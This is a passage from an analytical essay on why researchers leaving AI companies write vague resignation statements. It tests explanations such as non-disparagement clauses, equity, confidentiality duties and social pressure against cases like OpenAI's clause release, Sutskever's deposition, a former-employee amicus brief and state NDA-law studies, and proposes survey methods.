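| Starting chance is 10% | 13% | 5% |
| Starting chance is 60% | 67% | 43% |
| Authors who know of no failure are vague 20% of the time | 63% | 39% |
| Authors who know of no failure are vague 80% of the time | 30% | 14% |

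What a reader concludes from a vague letter depends heavily on what they believed before reading it. A reader who already distrusts the company will still distrust it afterward, and may believe that the letter proved them right.

The least obvious input is how often people write vaguely when they have nothing to hide. The more common this is, the weaker vagueness is as evidence that something is being withheld. If the rate is 60%, then even if every gagged author who knew of a failure were vague, the chance that a vague gagged author knew of one would rise only to 42% (300 out of 720). If the rate is 20%, a vague statement should raise suspicion even when the author is free to speak. Nobody seems to have measured this rate for AI researchers, but the forecasts, small disappointments and personal reasons described above all suggest that it isn't low.

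A direct answer can tell a reader more than a vague statement does. Suppose a reporter asks the 660 vague, gagged authors whether they have seen a serious failure. Half of those who know of none say no, but only 10% of those who know of one do, since most people would rather avoid the question than lie. That makes 210 honest denials and 24 false ones, so the chance that an author who says no knows of a failure is 24 out of 234, or about 10%, compared with 36% for all 660. The drop would be smaller if pressure from the company made false denials more common.

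Coxon's remark about Anthropic is a denial of this kind, and it should lower a reader's suspicion more than his thread raised it. But it covers only his four months there. He didn't say the same about OpenAI, where he had worked since 2023.

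## Testing the explanations against cases where a constraint was missing

Most departing researchers face several constraints at once, so almost any of the explanations can account for a vague statement. Cases where one constraint was missing are more useful, because each explanation predicts something different about them:

| If the main reason is | After a company lifts a clause | People with no clause or no shares | Later accounts |
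|---|---|---|---|
| Non-disparagement clauses | More criticism, in more detail | More specific than people who signed | Omitted facts come out after a release |
| Equity | Little change | More specific if they own no shares | Omitted facts come out after the author sells |
| Confidentiality duties | More criticism of public facts, few inside facts | Few inside facts | Omitted facts come out when a court requires answers |
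| Colleagues, reputation and future work | Little change | Little change | Omitted facts come out when others speak too, or someone asks directly |
| Nothing specific to withhold | Little change | Little change | Nothing important comes out |

Most of the evidence concerns OpenAI, which lifted its clause for a large group of people on a known date and later faced a lawsuit in which former insiders testified under oath.

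### After OpenAI lifted the clause

If the clause was the main reason former OpenAI staff stayed vague, some of them should have become more specific after the company released them from it in the summer of 2024.

People disputed at first how many former employees OpenAI had released, since only five had said so publicly. Kelsey Piper, who had broken the story for Vox, replied in the comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that she was confident the release was wide. About half a dozen former employees had spoken to her beforehand, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. She could see nothing they had in common that would have made the company favour them. People who signed before 2019 didn't reliably get an email, she said, but those she knew of could get a release by asking. The exceptions she knew of were mutual agreements, including Ilya Sutskever's.

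According to Piper, the overwhelming majority of those who got the email made no immediate public comment. Those who did comment in the canary discussion mostly described the agreement. Beth Barnes and Jacob Hilton explained what they had signed and what the company had since told them, but neither described a safety-related event at OpenAI. Hilton thought the contract's main effect depended on how constrained people felt by it, and that some signers may never have noticed the clause.

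The ideal test would compare two statements by the same released person on the same subject, one from before May 2024 and one from after. There don't seem to be any good pairs. People who had signed usually hadn't published any complaint before then, so they had no vague one to fill in later.

Jan Leike criticised OpenAI both before and after the release, although it isn't known whether he ever signed. His May 2024 thread described a team short of computing power. When OpenAI later planned to change its corporate structure, he wrote that this was "Not what I signed up for when I joined OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. This remark was shorter and less informative than his thread, and it concerned a plan the company had already announced.

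None of this supports the view that the clause made people vague. It may still have kept them silent, and releasing them from it later can't fully undo that. If someone left in 2021 with a complaint about a particular launch, the complaint would have been three years old by the time OpenAI let them make it public.

Around the time of the release, OpenAI also promised not to cancel anyone's vested shares, and in June it gave former staff better access to tender offers. If people had become much more specific that summer, it would have been hard to tell which change was responsible.

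### People with no clause, and people who spoke despite one

Daniel Kokotajlo's case is the best test of what happens without a non-disparagement clause, because he refused OpenAI's exit agreement and then kept talking. His remarks became more specific during 2024. In the spring he said he had lost confidence in the company, in June he made the allegation about Microsoft's testing of GPT-4, and in August he gave a count of departed safety staff.

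His legal position on criticism was the same throughout, so the clause can't explain the change. His shares can't easily explain it either. When he was vaguest, he believed he had given them up, and by the time he became specific, OpenAI had promised not to cancel them. If concern for his shares had made him vague, he should have become more careful. More likely, he became specific because he had joined a group that was talking to reporters, who ask follow-up questions. He had also said early on that he wasn't sure yet what he wanted to say.

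Geoffrey Irving was even less constrained. He wrote in the canary discussion that he had never been under a non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI and had left before his first shares vested. A former colleague pointed to a thread Irving had posted during the board crisis of November 2023 to show that he was willing to criticise the company. This fits the view that people say more when they have no such agreement and no equity. But others in the same discussion, such as Remco Zwetsloot, reported only that they had never signed, so not everyone without an agreement became a critic.

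Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch, who resigned from Google DeepMind over military work, criticised the company while bound by its lifetime clause. Biddle reports that Liguori, who joined in 2023, used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after Google announced its classified Pentagon contract in April 2026. She was more specific than Kokotajlo was in his first remarks, although she was under a lifetime ban and he was under none.

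The passages Biddle quotes from Liguori's farewell letter to colleagues are much less specific than her interviews. In the letter, she urged them to "stay human" and wrote that she no longer believed their technology would do more good than harm. In interviews, she explained how learning about particular contracts had changed her mind. Jacob Coxon's interviews also contained details that his thread lacked. A resignation statement may therefore be a poor guide to what its author would say if asked.

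### What Sutskever said under oath

On 1 October 2025, Sutskever had to answer questions under oath in a pretrial deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman. Musk claimed that they had betrayed the company's non-profit mission. Lawyers for both sides questioned Sutskever for most of a day, and his own lawyer limited the deposition to seven hours.

Sutskever's farewell in May 2024 expressed only trust in the company's leaders. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that some months earlier, in 2023, he had sent OpenAI's independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman on its first page of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever testified that this had been his view at the time and that he had thought the board should dismiss Altman. He had been considering it for at least a year.

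He hadn't sent the memo to Altman because, he said, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", meaning the board's discussions. He sent it to the directors as a disappearing email because he feared leaks. A second memo was critical of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

People had spent two years asking "What did Ilya see?", and much of what Ilya Sutskever saw seems to have been screenshots. He said that most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He had included them to "paint a picture from a large number of small pieces of evidence". It hadn't occurred to him to check the stories with several of the people they concerned.

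One episode in the memo directly concerned safety, namely whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, had to go before the deployment safety board (DSB), which reviewed releases. Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. In 2023 he had thought he knew, but only from secondhand accounts. He said the affair had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

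Musk's lawyer also asked Sutskever why he had left OpenAI. Sutskever answered that he "had a big new vision" and that it suited a new company better. This matches his farewell, which mentioned a project that meant a lot to him. He began his answer with "ultimately", which allows for other reasons, but the lawyer went straight on to ask about Sutskever's shares.

Under oath, he disclosed a great deal that his farewell had omitted, but no hidden reason for leaving. Concealing such a reason would have carried the greatest legal risk at that point, so his answer supports taking his stated reason at face value, though it is only one sentence long.

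The deposition also helps distinguish the effects of the different constraints. According to Piper, OpenAI's release hadn't covered his mutual agreement, so it probably wasn't what freed him to speak. His financial interest in OpenAI had grown since he left, and he thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. None of this stopped him from confirming the memo. He said that in the days after the board removed Altman, he hadn't been concerned about losing his equity.

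The difference was that lawyers were questioning him and he had to answer truthfully. Courts generally don't let a private contract stop a witness from answering a proper question. Witnesses who aren't parties to a case normally appear under a subpoena, an order to testify, so they can also tell former colleagues that they had no choice. Being questioned in court therefore reduces both the contractual risk and the social consequences of speaking, and this case doesn't show which mattered more.

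The passage of time also helped. In March 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* had published a long account of Altman's dismissal. The lawyers read passages of it aloud to Sutskever, so he was partly confirming a story that other people had already told.

He repeated the main points at the trial in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that he confirmed the memo and its complaint that Altman's conduct was reducing trust and productivity at the company. He also said he later backtracked and signed a letter supporting Altman's return. According to a report carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE, he testified that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. Helen Toner, a former board member, told the court in a video that the board had "no one single cause" for removing Altman. She described a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to the board's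 oversight. Murati also testified that Altman had undermined her and hadn't always told the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

This resembles the idea that people leave after many small disappointments, with no single incident to report. But Sutskever's memo shows that someone with that kind of grievance can give many detailed examples of it. He was extremely specific in private but didn't mention the grievance in his farewell. He may have changed his mind in between, and no one asks him about the farewell in the published excerpts.

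### The brief by twelve former employees

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees volunteered to be heard in the same lawsuit. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reports that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig filed an amicus brief for them, a document that lets outsiders give a court their view of a case. Most had worked on safety, alignment or policy. They included Kokotajlo, Hilton and William Saunders, as well as Rosie Campbell and Steven Adler, who had both written vague resignation statements.

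The brief does far better on the five questions than Campbell's or Adler's farewell did:

- **What happened?** OpenAI planned to move control from its non-profit to a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit.
- **Who decided?** OpenAI's leadership, with Altman's own promises about non-profit control quoted against the plan.
- **When?** The company announced the plan in December 2024.
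- **On what evidence?** The company's charter, Altman's testimony to the Senate in May 2023 and the signers' memories of how OpenAI had recruited them.
- **What should change?** The non-profit should keep control.

Some of that evidence came from inside the company. The Decoder reports that the signers claim OpenAI used its non-profit structure to recruit people who worried about safety, and that some of those people turned down Google or Anthropic because of that structure. Firstpost's *Ex-OpenAI staffers side with Elon Musk over firm's for-profit transition, file lawsuit* (2025) describes a staff meeting around the end of 2020 at which Altman reportedly called the non-profit's governance "critical".

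The signers also spelled out how the plan could affect safety. OpenAI had promised in its charter to stop competing with another safety-minded project that was close to building AGI, and to start assisting it. The signers argued in the brief that shareholders in control of the company would have every reason to race that project instead and perhaps cut corners. Readers can check this argument about incentives without confidential information.

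However, neither Goldman nor The Decoder reports that the brief described a failed safety test or explained the "shifts" that had unsettled Campbell. The brief was specific about a different subject. Campbell could have been withholding something in November 2024 and still have been withholding it in April.

Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, made the most personal accusation. In a three-page declaration, he called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew about the exit agreements. His main evidence was the signed documents Vox had published a year earlier. OpenAI didn't comment on what the filing said about Altman, but told Goldman that its non-profit "isn't going anywhere".

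Markov had a strong financial reason to stay out of it. He told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. He also worked for a competitor, and he would have gained more by praising OpenAI than by making three pages of accusations. His case is the clearest evidence that owning vested shares doesn't by itself keep people vague, at least once a company has promised not to cancel the shares.

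An oath can't explain the brief as a whole. Witness declarations normally carry a penalty for lying, but the other eleven spoke through a lawyer's argument, and nobody had ordered any of them to take part. Release from the clause doesn't explain it well either. OpenAI had released Hilton, but Kokotajlo had refused the clause and Gretchen Krueger had never been under it. The public record mostly doesn't show what the others had signed.

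They did have three things that the author of a farewell post usually lacks: the company had announced a definite plan they could object to, a law professor had handled the drafting, and there were twelve of them. A company would find it awkward to retaliate against a dozen people at once, so the brief fits the view that informal penalties matter. It fits equally well with the simpler idea that people are specific when they have something specific and public to discuss.

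The judge refused to accept the brief. She wrote in her order that the brief contained factual assertions and didn't help with the legal issues she had to decide at that stage.

### When three states limited secrecy agreements

A few well-known people can't show how much contracts matter on average, so the best evidence comes from ordinary workers. In *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022) studied what happened after California and New Jersey in 2019, and Illinois in 2020, stopped employers from using non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) to hide certain kinds of misconduct at work. The study uses "NDA" broadly to cover both non-disparagement clauses and confidentiality duties.

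The data were reviews on Glassdoor, a website where current and former employees rate companies and list their good and bad points. The researchers also knew roughly how common NDAs were in each industry from an earlier survey. It had found that NDAs covered 57% of American workers, from 41% in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services.

Simply comparing reviews before and after each law would be misleading, because ratings might have fallen anyway. The researchers therefore checked whether ratings fell more in industries where NDAs were common, and whether that gap grew more in the three states than elsewhere. Some invented changes in average star ratings show how this works:

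| | NDAs common | NDAs rare | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| States with a new law | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Other states | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Ratings in the top left cell fell by 0.20 stars, but not all of that is due to the law. Subtracting the change in industries where NDAs are rare removes anything that affected all workers in those states, and leaves a fall of 0.15. Subtracting the same gap in other states removes anything that affected NDA-heavy industries nationwide, and leaves 0.13. This triple-differences design can still give a wrong estimate if something else affected only NDA-heavy industries in those three states at that time.

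The effects were moderate but fairly consistent. Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) gives the results from the version published in the journal PNAS. Average ratings fell by about 6%, or roughly a fifth of a star for a company rated 3.5. Mentions of harassment rose by 24%, and the section for a company's bad points grew about 8% longer. The section for good points stayed the same length, as one would expect if NDAs had been holding back criticism in particular.

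The 2022 version also found that reviewers became about 20% less likely to hide details such as their job title, and that complaints to federal agencies about discrimination and workplace safety seemed to rise. Between 20% and 30% of the effects on ratings and concealment could have come from news coverage that drew attention to NDAs. The researchers think the laws led people to report bad experiences they had already had, rather than making workplaces worse.

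This is good evidence that such contracts suppress criticism, including criticism that outsiders would find useful. It applies only partly to AI researchers. Glassdoor reviewers usually don't give their names, but researchers who publish resignation statements do, so they risk their reputations as well as a lawsuit. The laws also banned retaliation, so the study can't separate the fear of being sued from the fear of informal punishment.

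The most important difference is that the laws protected only people who disclosed unlawful conduct or, in New Jersey, claims of discrimination, retaliation or harassment. Cutting a safety test short is often legal, so these laws often didn't cover disclosing it. California's law even applied to agreements people had already signed, yet OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, went on using its exit agreement for five more years.

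Most of the effect came from people writing their first review. Among departing AI researchers, the closest parallel seems to be silent leavers starting to speak, rather than those who made vague statements becoming clearer. This fits the OpenAI cases, which suggest that a non-disparagement clause is more likely to keep people silent than to make them speak in hints.

Another study brings the evidence a little closer to resignation statements. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found that press coverage of affected companies increased after states weakened NDAs that covered misconduct. The additional articles were mainly about legal issues and corporate responsibility, and coverage also became more negative. The increase was concentrated among large, well-known companies. AI companies are well known, but an employee can help a reporter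 with a story without being named in it.

### The cases side by side

The table below shows what is publicly known about each person's constraints when they spoke. "Not known" means that neither the person nor a reporter has said whether the constraint applied. Most researchers at these companies have probably signed a confidentiality agreement, but the table counts one only where there is specific evidence.

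| Case | Non-disparagement clause | Shares in the company | Confidentiality duty | What they named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever's farewell, 2024 | Mutual; signing date not known | Yes | Not known | No problem at all |
| Sutskever's deposition, 2025 | Mutual; not in the 2024 release | Yes | Not known | Altman, and episodes from a memo |
| Leike, May 2024 | Not known | Not known | Not known | A shortage of computing power |
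| Kokotajlo, spring 2024 | None | Expected to lose them | Yes | No event |
| Kokotajlo, summer 2024 | None | Probably kept them | Yes | An alleged untested release; a headcount |
| Barnes, 2024 | Released by email | None | Not known | The exit agreement |
| Hilton, 2024 | Released | Yes | Not known | The exit agreement |
| Campbell, November 2024 | Not known | Not known | Not known | One dissolved team |
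| Adler, January 2025 | Not known | Not known | Not known | No event |
| Markov, April 2025 | Not known | Yes | Not known | Altman, and what he told staff |
| Hitzig, February 2026 | Not known | Not known | Not known | A public decision on advertising |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Not known | Not known | Yes | No event |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Not known | None | Not known | One public incident, at OpenAI |
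| Liguori, October 2026 | For life | Not known | Not known | Two public contracts |
| Kirsch, October 2026 | For life | Not known | Yes | The clause itself; a public contract |

Twenty-five of the 45 cells about constraints are marked "not known". Nobody in the table is known to have been free of all three constraints, so the table has no confirmed example of a statement by an unconstrained researcher.

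Sutskever and Markov both named Altman while they had a large financial interest in OpenAI, whereas Coxon, who had no shares in Anthropic, described no event there. The simplest equity view predicts the opposite, but three people could easily differ for other reasons, such as how long they had been at their companies.

The most serious problem with the comparison is probably that the statements were about different subjects. Hitzig, Liguori and Kirsch had public decisions to criticise, while Sharma and Campbell seem to have written about values and culture. Sutskever's memo was about how a chief executive treated his colleagues. If people who object to announced decisions are naturally more specific, the table would look much the same whether or not contracts had any effect.

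The circumstances differed as well. Sutskever was answering lawyers who had his memo in front of them, and Campbell was saying goodbye to friends. The table, like the seven statements compared earlier, leaves out people who left without commenting publicly.

### Evidence that would separate the views

Companies could start by publishing every version of their standard exit agreements, with the dates each was in use. Outsiders could then often tell from a researcher's departure date which clauses applied. They could also compare people who left just before a change in terms with those who left just after, since the two groups would otherwise be quite similar.

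A confidential survey of former staff would add information that no contract contains. It could ask whether they had signed a clause, roughly what their shares were worth, whether they knew of a specific problem the company hadn't disclosed, and whether they had left it out of a public statement, and if so, why. An outside body such as a university would have to run the survey, since few people would trust one from their former employer.

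The survey would need far more people than the table contains. If 50% of leavers without a clause publish something specific, compared with 30% of those with one, the difference is 20 percentage points. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance alone typically moves it, is √(0.5 × 0.5/n + 0.3 × 0.7/n). With six people in each group, that is about 28 points, which is larger than the difference itself. With a hundred in each group, it is about 7 points, which is small enough to detect the difference.

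Some former staff might worry that even answering "yes" to the question about an undisclosed problem would breach their confidentiality agreement. Survey researchers have an old method for this, called randomised response. Each person privately tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers honestly if it lands tails. Nobody can then tell from a single "yes" whether that person knows of a problem. If 62% of people say "yes", about 50 of those percentage points come from the coin and the other 12 come from the half who answered honestly, so about 24% of leavers know of an undisclosed problem. The method makes the estimate less precise, and some people may still refuse to take part.

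Reporters could ask every departing researcher whether they signed anything that limits what they can say about the company, whether they still own shares in it, and whether they saw a specific safety failure that it hasn't made public. Some would decline to answer, but a refusal would be informative if others who left the same team at the same time had answered.
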